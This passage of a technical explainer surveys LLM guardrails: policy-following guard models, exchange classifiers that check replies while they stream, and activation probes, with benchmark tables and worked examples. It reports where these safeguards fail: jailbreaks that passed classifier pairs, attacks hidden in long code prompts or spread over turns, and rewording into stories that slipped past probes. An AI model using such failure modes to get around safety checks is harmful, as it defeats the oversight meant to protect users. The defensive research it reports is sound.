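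The action logs in that test were not in the training data, but some of the rules may have been. Training on four types of website and testing on the fifth is a better measure of how the guardrail handles unfamiliar rules. This gave an average F1 of 90.9, compared with 93.2 on the familiar types. About 90% of the errors in the main test were missed violations, often of limits that apply to several actions combined, such as a cap on total spending.

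Pham and colleagues ran both guards on both benchmarks, along with two general models prompted to act as judges. The table gives F1 scores.

| Guard | DynaBench (chats) | PolicyGuardBench (agent logs) |
|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-4B | 75.5 | 59.3 |
| PolicyGuard-4B | 72.0 | 87.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 13.2 | 59.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted | 75.3 | 63.0 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 76.9 | 81.8 |

DynaGuard can take any rule as input, but its F1 of 59.5 on PolicyGuardBench (last column) is no better than a guard would get by flagging every case. About 42.4% of the cases are violations, so flagging everything gives a precision of 0.424, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 59.5. A guard that accepts new rules may still fail on a new kind of record, such as agent logs.

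### Whether the guard follows the rule it receives

A guard can score well on unseen rules without using their text, because it may have learned that certain conversations look bad. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested this by taking conversations that broke a rule and deleting only that rule from the policy, which makes "safe" the correct answer. A general Qwen3 model with four billion parameters changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B did so in only 36%. Reordering the rules, which should make no difference, lowered DynaGuard's average accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%.

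Li and colleagues were building a competitor to DynaGuard, and the deletion test assumes that no remaining rule forbids the same conduct. Even so, the result is a problem for operators who change rules often. A bank that starts to allow investment advice could delete its ban and find that the guard still blocks the advice.

*SingGuard* (2026) attributes the problem to a shortcut between surface patterns and fixed labels. To counter it, the training examples show the same content under different rules, and the label is worked out again each time. Llama Guard's training applies the same idea by deleting categories, but *SingGuard* also edits rules and adds new ones.

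### A general model as judge

An operator can also give a general-purpose model the rule and the conversation and ask for a verdict, with no special training. This takes an afternoon to set up, and the operator can switch to a better model as soon as one is released. A large model also has more factual knowledge, which should help with the rules that DynaGuard handles worst.

Large models can be very accurate at this task, but they are slow. On Wen and colleagues' agent logs, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters scored 88.8, slightly above PolicyGuard-4B, but took 305 milliseconds per check, more than 13 times as long. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 86.8 and took 1.2 seconds. These are old models, and newer ones may well judge better, but an operator who checks every turn still pays to run a large model each time.

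A larger model doesn't always make a better guardrail either. *GuardSet-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guardrails on rules drawn from official documents in eight fields. On the finance rules, a guard that used GPT-4o scored an F1 of 85.9 and missed about a quarter of the violations. IBM's Granite Guardian, with three billion parameters, scored 90.4 and missed 14%.

Consistent results are harder to get. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 86.8 on PolicyGuardBench in Wen and colleagues' test, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 63.0 in Pham and colleagues'. The gap is more likely to come from different prompts or set-up than from the newer model being so much worse at reading rules. Results also vary between runs of the same prompt. Over six runs on DynaBench, the F1 of GPT-4o-mini had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, compared with 0.4 for DynaGuard-8B.

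A judge model run by an outside provider has its own safeguards. Wen and colleagues had to use Gemini 1.5 Pro because the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro automatically blocked its outputs on their task.

### One rule that depends on an earlier turn

To apply the rule about confirming identity, the guardrail has to check at each turn whether the bank has confirmed who the user is and whether the reply discusses the account.

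| | Has the bank confirmed identity? | Does the reply discuss the account? |
|---|---|---|
| Colang flow | A variable from the login software | A match between the user's message and sample sentences |
| Guard model with a text policy | The transcript, plus any status the application adds | The guard's reading of the rule and the reply |
| Prompted general model | The same | The same, usually with more knowledge and more delay |

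The flow is reliable for checking identity but weak at judging content, and the reverse is true of both kinds of model. If a user writes "I already confirmed this by phone", the variable doesn't change, but a model that sees only the transcript may treat the claim as true. It may also wrongly flag a legitimate customer if the application has trimmed the confirmation turn from a long history.

The order of events can also cause errors. Suppose the assistant reveals a balance in the second turn and the user confirms their identity in the third. The reply in the second turn broke the rule, but the one in the fourth does not. A guard that checks whether the conversation as a whole breaks the rule will keep flagging it until the end, so the policy must specify which reply to check.

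A sensible design uses the best mechanism for each question. The login software supplies the identity status, the application passes it to a text-reading guard as a separate line, and the policy requires the guard to accept no other evidence of identity.

With this rule, the guard no longer has to tell the intruder from the carer in the aunt conversation. The assistant can explain to either of them how the bank registers a power of attorney, and it gives neither of them access. The bank still has to define "discuss the account". For example, whether the bank would notify the aunt about a login could count as general information or as a detail of her account, and the guard can't be expected to decide which.

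### What reasoning adds and how long it takes

Reasoning before a verdict should help with rules like this one, since the guard has to connect two turns. *AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measures what reasoning adds on policies from 20 categories left out of its own guard's training. The test uses single inputs, not conversations. The delays are averages over this test and five others on the same hardware.

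| Guard | Reasoning | F1 on new policies | Seconds per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B | None | 79.6 | 2.3 |
| DynaGuard-8B | Full | 79.4 | 6.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Low | 86.7 | 8.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Medium | 86.6 | 22.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | High | 77.7 | 63.0 |
| AdaGuard | None | 86.6 | 2.6 |
| AdaGuard | Only on hard cases | 88.2 | 7.5 |
| AdaGuard | Full | 88.2 | 11.6 |

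Reasoning adds 1.6 points to AdaGuard's score and nothing to DynaGuard's. High reasoning effort makes gpt-oss-safeguard much worse. The cause is unclear, but the model wrote about 1,600 tokens per check at this setting, and some answers may have hit a length limit before the verdict. Gemma 4, a general model with 26 billion parameters, beat all of them with a score of 88.8 in 3.9 seconds.

AdaGuard learns when to reason. During training, whenever it reasons about a case, the developers also sample a verdict without reasoning. The reward is highest if reasoning corrected a wrong verdict, and the penalty is heaviest if it made a right verdict wrong. AdaGuard is as accurate as it would be if it always reasoned and takes about two thirds of the time, but that is still nearly three times as long as without reasoning.

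The main evidence on whether reasoning helps in conversations is DynaGuard's gain of 0.6 points on DynaBench, but 543 cases are too few to draw much from such a small difference. Hoover and colleagues also trained a smaller model on custom rules alone. It scored 75.9 on DynaBench when trained with labels only, and 75.4 when trained with reasoning and reinforcement learning. On WildGuard, a test of ordinary safety that this training did not cover, adding reasoning and reinforcement learning raised the score from 53.2 to 68.0, though part of this gain may come from the reinforcement learning. Together with Li and colleagues' deletion test, these results suggest that reasoning helps most when a case is unlike the training data, and that a guard trained on similar cases can usually answer without reasoning first.

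Operators may want a guardrail's explanations for other purposes, such as telling the assistant what to fix. DynaGuard can write an explanation after its verdict, so a reply that passes doesn't have to wait for one. When Hoover and colleagues passed its explanations to another model that had failed to follow instructions, that model's accuracy rose from 57.3% to 63.8%.

Some newer guards reason by passing internal states from one step to the next, and produce text only for the verdict. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that its eight-billion-parameter version took 57 milliseconds on a general safety test, against 792 for a guard that wrote its reasoning, and scored slightly higher (82.8 against 81.0). Li and colleagues' guard, LPG, uses ten such steps and runs about 11 times as fast as a Qwen3 model that reasons in text. The operator can't read these steps, but LPG names the rule it considers broken,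 so a reviewer can at least check that rule against the conversation.

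## Checking a reply in context while it is being written

An operator can place a guard at three points, and the guard can only classify the text it receives there. An input check covers the conversation before the main model answers, an output check covers only the reply, and an exchange classifier covers the reply together with the conversation that led to it.

Suppose the bank's assistant writes, "Choose 'forgotten password' on the login page and follow the steps." This is a good answer for a customer who has forgotten their own password, but not for a user who has said they want to get into an aunt's account without her knowledge. An output check receives only the answer, so it can't tell the two cases apart. An input check receives the user's admission, but it has to act before the assistant answers, so it can't tell whether the assistant would have declined. An exchange classifier receives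 both the admission and the answer.

Context can also cause a classifier to misjudge a reply. Models in the Llama Guard family tend to flag a reply because the message before it was harmful, so an exchange classifier has to be trained to treat a refusal as acceptable however harmful the request was.

In Anthropic's older pair of classifiers, the input classifier accounted for most of the drop in successful attacks. Sharma and colleagues tested several versions of the system on a tenth of the prompts from their red-teaming programme. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with only its trained refusals, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. These results may understate the output classifier's usefulness, since it could catch only what the input classifier had missed.

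Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that, in further testing, some attacks passed both classifiers because neither the request nor the reply looked harmful on its own. They replaced the pair with one exchange classifier, which judges the reply in context.

### How an exchange classifier follows a reply

1. The classifier reads the conversation up to the user's newest message and scores it, as an input classifier would. If the score is too high, the main model doesn't answer.
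2. Otherwise the main model starts writing, and the classifier receives the new tokens in batches.
3. After each batch, the classifier scores the reply so far as a continuation of the conversation.
4. If a score crosses the threshold, the system stops the reply. If none does, the reply runs to its end.

Rereading the whole conversation for every batch would take a great deal of computation. With Anthropic's earlier averages of 19,323 input tokens and 607 reply tokens, and batches of 32 tokens (an invented size), a classifier that started over for each batch would process about 390,000 tokens to check one reply.

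The classifier can avoid reprocessing earlier text because a language model's intermediate results for a token don't change when more text follows. It stores these results and processes only the new batch, which reduces the total to about 20,000 tokens. Cunningham and colleagues didn't need to train a new model, since their standard input classifier also worked well on exchanges.

### Thirteen failures and two

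Cunningham and colleagues compared the old and new designs by paying outside testers to look for universal jailbreaks. The testers had eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each question, a language model listed key points from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer counted as harmful if it covered at least half as many of these points as an unguarded model's answer did.

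A high-risk failure is an attack that gets harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions. Dividing the number of these failures by the number of queries gives a rate that accounts for different amounts of testing. Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from people whose queries the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude anyone using the access for something other than testing.

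They set the thresholds of both systems to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat.

| | Input and output classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Red-team queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk failures | 13 | 2 |
| Failures per thousand queries | 0.0187 | 0.0089 |
| Attacks that answered all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Testers' own estimate of hours to find one | 27 on average | 100 |
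| Refusals in the first week on live traffic | 0.073% | 0.038% |
| Computing cost of the safeguard (older system = 100) | 100 | 150 |

The exchange classifier's failure rate is less than half the older system's, but that rate is based on only two failures. If the systems were equally robust and the failures independent, the exchange classifier would still have two or fewer failures about a quarter of the time. The rates for attacks that answered all eight questions are close, at 0.0058 and 0.0044 per thousand queries.

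Two other results make the improvement more believable. The one attack that fully succeeded against the exchange classifier took much longer to find, and a later two-stage system built from exchange classifiers had almost the same failure rate over 569,000 queries.

The main models differed, which complicates the comparison. Cunningham and colleagues don't expect this to matter much, because the earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. Still, Opus 4 may have refused more of the attacks by itself, or given fuller answers to those that got through, and the experiment can't separate these effects from the classifier's.

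The failure rate is also not the share of harmful requests that get through, because most queries in such a programme are steps in developing an attack. A tester who sends thousands of small variations adds more to the denominator than one who sends ten carefully planned queries.

The 50% increase in compute is relative to what the older safeguards used, not to what the whole service uses. The increase comes from checking replies with a model the size of Claude Haiku instead of a smaller one.

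### What the user has already seen

Most chat services stream their replies, showing each piece of text as the model writes it. If a guard checks only the finished reply, the operator must either make the user wait or show unchecked text. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) use the term "exposure window" for the period when unsafe text may already be on the screen.

One way to close this window is to hold back a little text. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a buffer that releases a sentence only after the guard has passed it. The main model writes the next sentence during the check.

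Yu and colleagues estimated the delay by replaying stored replies at different speeds. The average reply had 160 tokens in 16 pieces, and each check took 36 milliseconds. If the model stopped for every check, the reply would take 576 milliseconds longer. With the buffer, the added time was 36 milliseconds at speeds up to 160 tokens per second, because writing the next piece took longer than checking the last one. At 320 tokens per second, writing a piece took less time than checking one, and the added time rose to about 100 milliseconds.

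At 20 tokens per second, the user also waits about half a second for the first piece to appear, which most people would probably tolerate in a written chat.

Without a buffer, the amount of harmful text a user sees depends on how quickly the guard decides. The streaming guards that Kavumba and colleagues timed took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision. Even the longest of these times was slightly shorter than the time an eight-billion-parameter main model took to write one token. A guard this fast can stop a reply almost as soon as the reply's score crosses the threshold, so most of the harmful text that users see is text the guard scored too low.

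A buffer can hold back only the current reply. In the conversation about the aunt, the user asks in the fourth turn whether the bank would notify her if somebody else used her account. If the guard first flags the conversation at the sixth turn, the user has already had that answer for two turns. An exchange classifier can use the fourth turn to judge the sixth, but the operator can't take back the answer to the fourth.

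### Labels for an unfinished reply

A guard that scores a reply as it is being written needs training examples of unfinished replies, and it isn't obvious how to label them. Sharma and colleagues labeled them by whether the finished reply was harmful, and trained their output classifier to predict that label at every token.

The trouble is that a harmful reply often has a harmless opening. Suppose two replies begin with the same paragraph and only one of them turns harmful. Training on one pushes the paragraph's score towards 1, and training on the other pushes it towards 0. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, the score settles around 0.5 even though there is nothing wrong with the paragraph. (Their newer classifiers keep the whole-exchange labels but use a different loss function.)

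Two other kinds of label avoid this problem. The table shows how each would apply to a reply that begins, "To get into your aunt's account, start by".

| What the guard learns to predict | Example | Likely score for this opening |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the finished reply is harmful | Anthropic's older output classifier | Depends on how similar replies ended in the training data |
| Whether the text so far is already harmful | Qwen3Guard-Stream | Low |
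| How harmful the likely continuations are | StreamGuard | High if most continuations explain how to break in |

Kavumba and colleagues built their own guard, StreamGuard. To label an unfinished reply, they had four language models each write four continuations, scored all 16 with an existing guard model, and averaged the scores. If 12 continuations scored 1 and the others 0, the label would be 0.75.

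A forecast of this kind can stop a reply before anything harmful appears, but it can also stop one that would have been harmless. For example, the sentence about the aunt's account could continue with "registering your power of attorney at a branch". When Kavumba and colleagues labelled each opening by its worst continuation instead of the average, the guard stopped more unsafe replies in time (95.1% against 92.6%). But it also wrongly flagged more harmless replies on a test full of alarming vocabulary (6.8% against 4.5%).

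### How often to score

More frequent checks shorten the delay but give the guard more chances to make a mistake, and a single flag stops the reply. Suppose each check has a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging harmless text, and the errors are independent. Checking 607-token replies in 19 batches would then stop 1.9% of the harmless ones, and checking them at every token would stop 46%. In practice the errors on neighbouring tokens are closely related, so the real increase is much smaller.

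It can still be large for a guard that has learned only from finished replies. Yu and colleagues ran the ordinary version of Qwen3Guard on growing replies from their own test set, in which the main model reasons before it answers. The guard flagged 45% of the safe replies at some point, compared with 13% for the streaming version. The ordinary version had an F1 of 95.3 on the finished replies, so its high score there did not predict how it would perform on unfinished ones.

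Yu and colleagues prefer to check after each sentence, because a single token carries little meaning. They trained their guard, SentGuard, on replies cut off at sentence boundaries, with extra examples from around the point where the harm begins. Across five test sets, it flagged on average 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences and 7.4% of safe replies at any point. The averages for Qwen3Guard-Stream, calculated from the published scores, are 69.6% and 9.3%.

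These detection figures count sentences from the start of the reply rather than from the first harmful sentence. If a reply turns harmful in its fifth sentence, a guard that flags the harmless first sentence gets full credit. Part of SentGuard's lead may therefore come from flagging replies before they turn harmful, though its lower rate of false alarms suggests this isn't the whole explanation.

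### Qwen3Guard-Stream

Qwen3Guard-Stream is a separate language model that reads the user's prompt and then each token of the reply. Two small classifiers on its final layer, one for the prompt and one for the reply, each assign a risk level (safe, controversial or unsafe) and a category, so the model doesn't have to write out a verdict. The first classifier scores the prompt once, at its end, and the second scores the reply at every token.

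The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes how the developers found the point at which each unsafe training reply became unsafe:

1. They cut the reply off after each token and had several language models continue it.
2. The ordinary Qwen3Guard judged the results. If at least 85% were unsafe or controversial, the token became a candidate.
3. A larger Qwen model then judged the text up to that token, with instructions not to guess what would come next.
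4. The first token that passed both tests became the boundary. Everything before it counted as safe, and everything from it onwards took the label of the whole reply.

The third step is there because some models will continue almost any opening in a harmful way, which would make innocent words look dangerous.

The guard acts only when it flags two tokens in a row, so that one odd token doesn't stop a reply. When controversial content counts as unsafe, the eight-billion-parameter version has an average F1 of 80.9 on English replies, against 83.6 for the ordinary version of the same size, so checking during the reply lowers F1 only modestly.

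To measure the delay, Zhao and colleagues had people mark the earliest unsafe sentence in 813 replies. The guard's first flag fell within that sentence in nearly 86% of cases. Replies that included the model's reasoning were harder for the guard, which detected the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of 569 such replies.

Kavumba and colleagues tested the eight-billion-parameter version again on the same 813 replies. It flagged 89.9% of them by the end of the marked sentence, flagged 2.2% too late and missed 7.9%. The first figure is higher than 86% partly because it also counts flags raised before the marked sentence. Their own StreamGuard flagged 92.6% on time and missed 4.9%.

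In 91% of the 813 replies, however, the marked sentence is the first one, so the test mostly measures whether a guard detects replies that are harmful from the start. Only about 70 replies become harmful later, which is where token-by-token checking should be most useful. The test also includes no safe replies, so a guard that flagged everything immediately would get a perfect score.

### PGuard

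*PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail from Alibaba that avoids the extra computation of running a second model. It uses the internal states that the main model already computes as it processes the prompt and writes the reply. The guardrail leaves the main model unchanged and adds a small trained module that scores 29 categories of risk.

The simplest version judges each position separately, while two others keep a running summary of what came before. On replies, a version with a running summary had an average F1 of 86.0, compared with 79.5 for the simplest version on the same main model. The summary also made the scores steadier. In one test, about 93% of the replies the guard flagged kept a high score for at least 50 tokens in a row with one type of summary, compared with 60–69% without a summary.

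Lin and colleagues labelled stretches of text rather than looking for an exact boundary token, and trained the module at positions near the end of each stretch. PGuard can report a score every ten tokens while still updating its summary after every token, which delays a check by at most nine tokens. With a main model of 122 billion parameters, the guard reduced the rate at which the service produced text by 0.8% to 2.3%.

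The table compares the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream with one version of PGuard. Of the PGuard versions for small main models, this one had the best F1 on replies. All the figures come from tests by Lin and colleagues.

| | Qwen3Guard-Stream | PGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1 on replies, eight test sets | 83.0 | 86.0 |
| Harmless replies flagged, two tests of overblocking | 0.45% | 4.43% |
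| Replies flagged in WildChat | 1.9% | 4.7% |

PGuard has a higher F1 than Qwen3Guard-Stream but flags about ten times as many harmless replies in the overblocking tests. Test sets for F1 contain a large share of violations, so a guard scores higher by catching more of them. In a service where nearly all replies are acceptable, false alarms would matter much more, and Qwen3Guard-Stream could easily be the better choice. An operator could raise PGuard's thresholds to reduce false alarms, but PGuard would then lose some of its lead in F1.

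Of the unsafe replies PGuard detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the text and 92.3% within the first fifth. These figures exclude the replies it missed, and they come from scoring the reply at every token rather than every ten tokens. Like SentGuard's figures, they are measured from the start of the reply, so they don't show how long the guard took to react once the harm began.

An operator also has to train a new module for each main model, even for a new version in the same family. Lin and colleagues tested PGuard's resistance to jailbreaks only on fixed sets of prompts. They leave attacks that adapt over several turns to future work, and say that the main model's internal states might give too little sign of harm in extended role-play.

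## Classifiers that read the model's internal activations

PGuard belongs to a family of guardrails that reuse the main model's computation. The simplest is the activation probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal numerical states instead of its text. A bank that rents a model normally can't access those states, so the company that runs the model has to build the probe.

### From activations to a score

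A large language model passes each token through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer produces a list of numbers, typically thousands, called the token's activations, and the next layer takes this list as its input. The activations also depend on the text before the token, because each layer mixes in information from earlier positions. The sixth message is identical in the two versions of the conversation about the aunt, but its activations differ because the fifth message differs.

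A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. For token *t* with activations *x_t*, weights *w* and a constant *b*:

*z_t* = *w* · *x_t* + *b*

*p_t* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z_t*))

The sum *z_t* is called a logit. The second formula, the sigmoid, turns it into a score between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5. Suppose a token has only three activations (2, −1 and 0.5), the weights are 1, 0.5 and −2, and *b* is −1. The logit is then −0.5 and the score is 0.38.

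Developers train the probe by running labelled conversations through the main model and adjusting only *w* and *b*, so the main model and its replies don't change. The training data limits what the probe can detect. The activations for the aunt's intruder and her carer may differ in ways that the learned weights ignore, especially if the probe was trained only on single messages.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, who developed Anthropic's exchange classifier, estimate the computation needed for a probe that reads every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters. They count 46 layers with 4,096 activations each, or 188,416 numbers per token. The probe does one multiplication and one addition for each number, about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard model with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

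A probe adds more overhead to a live service than this count suggests, because it also has to receive the activations and return its score before the user sees the text. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) measured this overhead on a model running on four GPUs with 64 simultaneous users. When the probe shared one of those GPUs, the service produced text 4.8% more slowly, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Moving the probe to a fifth GPU, which the operator has to pay for, reduced the slowdown to 0.6%.

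In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues reported in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size and added almost no computation.

### From token scores to one verdict

A probe scores every token, but the operator needs one verdict on the whole text. The rule for combining the scores matters a great deal when the text is long.

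An invented example has two prompts of 10,000 tokens each and a guardrail that flags a prompt if its combined logit is above 0. The first prompt is a code file containing a 40-token request for help with a cyberattack. Each token of the request has a logit of 4, and every other token has a logit of −2. The second prompt is harmless, but one alarming word has a logit of 6, and every other token has a logit of −2.

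| Rule | Formula | Harmful passage | One spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Σ *z_j* / *n* | −1.98 | −2.00 |
| Exponential moving average | max over *j* of *E_j*, where *E_j* = *αz_j* + (1 − *α*)*E*_(*j*−1) | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Attention | Σ *a_j v_j* / Σ *a_j* | 0.24 | −1.88 |
| MultiMax | Σ over heads of max over *j* of *v_j* | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Maximum of rolling means | max over *t* of the mean of the last *w* logits | 4.0 | −1.2 |

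The **mean** dilutes the harmful passage so much that no practical threshold could separate the attack from the harmless prompt (−1.98 versus −2.00).

**MultiMax** takes the highest value anywhere in the text, so it catches the attack but gives the harmless prompt an even higher score. A longer text also has more tokens that might produce a high value. In practice, MultiMax adds up the maximums from several "heads", each with its own learned weights, but the example has only one.

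An **exponential moving average** is updated at each token, and its highest value is used as the score. With *α* = 0.5, as in the table, the newest token counts for half, so a single spike still triggers a flag. With *α* = 0.1, the spike would raise the average only to −1.2, while the 40-token request would still raise it to about 3.9.

An **attention probe** learns how much each token should count. It computes a value *v_j* and a weight *a_j* = exp(*q* · *y_j*) for each token, then takes the weighted average of the values. Here *q* is a learned list of numbers and *y_j* is the token's activations after a small neural network has processed them. The example uses the logits as values and gives tokens in the request and the alarming word a weight of about 148 and all others 1, which is just enough to flag the attack. But every harmless token adds to the denominator of the average, so if the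 code file grew to 100,000 tokens, the combined logit would fall to −1.66 and the guardrail would miss the same request.

The **maximum of rolling means** averages the scores within each short window of tokens and takes the highest average. The table uses windows of ten tokens, while *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) uses 16. A single spike can't raise a window's average much, and a sustained high-scoring passage keeps its high score however long the prompt is.

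A short window can't directly combine clues that are far apart, such as the question about notices in the fourth turn of the bank conversation and the request for access in the sixth. The probe can connect them only if the activations at the sixth turn reflect the fourth. This is quite possible, because the main model has processed both turns, but no combining rule can guarantee it.

### Training a probe on unfinished replies

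Cunningham, Wei and colleagues made two changes to stop their whole-exchange labels from pushing the scores of harmless openings towards 0.5.

They first smooth the logits, replacing each one with the average of the latest 16:

*z̄_t* = (*z_t* + *z*_(*t*−1) + … + *z*_(*t*−15)) / 16

They then weight the error at each position by how harmful the probe currently rates it:

Loss = Σ *ω_t* × error(*y*, *z̄_t*), where *ω_t* = exp(*z̄_t*/*τ*) / Σ exp(*z̄_s*/*τ*)

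Here *y* is the label of the whole exchange, and the error is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe assigns to that label. The constant *τ*, which the developers set to 1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores.

Suppose a harmful exchange has two positions, a harmless opening with a smoothed logit of −4 and a harmful passage with a smoothed logit of 3. Compared with the label "harmful", the opening has an error of about 4.0. With equal weights, it would add 2.0 to the loss, and training would raise its score. With the new weights, its weight is less than 0.1% and it adds only about 0.004, so the probe can give the opening a low score with almost no penalty.

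If the same two logits came from a harmless exchange, the second position would have an error of 3.0 and nearly all the weight, so training would strongly reduce its score. This suits a guardrail that scores replies as they are generated, because one false flag is enough to stop a good reply.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and combining them worked best. Smoothing windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens did worse, as did probes that read only some of the layers. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe that read all layers, nearly matching the rate for a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. At the thresholds used, both refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

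However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. The 1.4% may be too low, because an attack counted as blocked if the probe flagged it at any point, even after some harmful text had appeared. The test cut conversations off at 20,000 tokens, so it gives little evidence about very long ones.

He, Sel and colleagues (2026) found in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* that probes trained this way still raise false alarms when a few sensitive terms appear in legitimate biology or chemistry. The softmax weighting is partly responsible because it concentrates training on the highest-scoring windows.

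He and colleagues instead average the eight highest windows, and penalise a probe whose scores vary widely within a harmless exchange. At a false positive rate of 1%, their method caught 35.55% more harmful exchanges than strong earlier probes. The gain is relative, so if an earlier probe caught 60%, theirs would catch about 81%. Adjacent windows overlap, so one extreme token can raise all eight. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the penalty rather than the averaging.

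### Google DeepMind's tests on Gemini

The best evidence on how the combining rules behave comes from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a January 2026 study by Google DeepMind. Kramár, Engels and colleagues trained probes on one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read only what the user sends, including in earlier turns, and not the model's replies.

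Most of the training data was short. It included 1,928 short attacks and 41 multi-turn attacks, plus short and multi-turn harmless security questions. Only one probe, used for comparison, was trained on long prompts. The developers chose thresholds using only short prompts and penalized false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily.

The long attacks were prompts of up to about a million tokens, with a short harmful request before, after or within a huge body of code. The multi-turn attacks were synthetic conversations that began with harmless or ambiguous questions and became openly malicious. The benign multi-turn "lookalikes" discussed similar subjects but never became malicious.

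| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Benign long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Benign lookalikes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Attention probe with MultiMax when tested | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% | 70.5% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
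| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

The selected probe computes an attention-weighted mean over each rolling ten-token window and takes the maximum. It missed far fewer long attacks than the plain attention probe, even though neither was trained on long prompts. The plain attention probe flagged none of the benign long prompts and missed most of the long attacks, as the dilution in the worked example would predict. Kramár and colleagues describe this probe as too quick to flag long prompts, but their results show the reverse.

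When attention was replaced with MultiMax after training, the probe caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of the benign long prompts.

Training on long prompts also solved the length problem, but at 22 times the training cost. It helped much less with conversations, where the attention probe's miss rate fell from 35.9% to 29.3%. Length is therefore not the main reason that probes miss multi-turn attacks. The main reason may be that the training set had only 41 examples.

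Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half as many multi-turn attacks as the selected probe, but it also flagged more of the harmless lookalikes, so part of the difference is that it flags conversations more readily. Among the probes trained with a simple mean, the moving-average probe missed the fewest attacks, but it flagged three quarters of the lookalikes, too many for it to be usable by people teaching or studying computer security.

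The lookalike rates are based on very few cases. They are all consistent with a test set of 61 conversations, of which the selected probe would have flagged seven and Gemini 2.5 Flash twelve. The multi-turn attacks also eventually became explicit, so the test doesn't show how a probe handles a conversation in which every message is ambiguous.

The probes were also vulnerable to rewording. When another model rewrote short attacks as stories, the selected probe missed 42.5% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7%. The probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than Gemini did (2.4% compared with 8.7%).

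Overall, the selected probe reliably beat the older designs, but not the other leading ones. One of these came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve a score. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs. The study tested two of them in detail, and both used some form of maximum. Google has since deployed misuse probes on Gemini. Kramár and colleagues also found that deferring uncertain cases to a larger model reduced errors further.

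### Probes that carry information forward

A probe can also keep a memory of its own. The Iris Cyber Probe, which Alfano and colleagues built for Reflection AI's model Beam, keeps a short list of numbers that it updates at every token. The update works like a moving average in which *α* changes from token to token, so the probe can learn to keep an important clue and ignore routine text. The list stays the same size however long the conversation gets.

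The probe was trained on more than a million labelled "chunks" from agent logs, where each chunk is one request, action or explanation. A language model labelled each chunk in light of everything before it. This method would label the intruder's sixth message to the bank as harmful and the assistant's refusal as harmless, which a single label for the whole conversation can't do.

The probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks and flagged 5.4% of benign logs. Kimi K3, a general language model that read the text, detected 72.7% with its threshold set in the same way. The comparison favours the probe because its training labels came from the same process as the test labels, while Kimi K3 worked only from a written policy, with one call per chunk. The test also excluded chunks whose labels the process could not resolve.

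With 10,000 training chunks, the probe with memory located harm about as well as one without, and it did better only when trained on more data. This may be relevant to Gemini's results, since a probe is unlikely to learn how turns relate to each other from 41 attacks.

Alfano and colleagues also compared training the probe on chunk labels with training it on one label per log. Chunk labels made it better at locating harm, while whole-log labels made it better at detecting whether a log contained any. Chunk labels therefore better suit an operator who wants to stop a particular reply, and whole-log labels one who sends whole conversations to a reviewer.

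The probe and the text-reading models both got worse at detection as the preceding text grew longer. The probe did better at every length, but only 29 logs had harmful or harmless chunks after 128,000 tokens. On isolated requests, the text-reading models did better than the probe at low false positive rates. They also flagged at most 0.09% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, while the probe flagged 0.56%.

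Another proposal is to measure how the model's activations change between turns. *NeuroFilter* (2026) calls this "activation velocity":

*v_t* = (*a_t* − *a*_(*t*−1)) / Δ*t*

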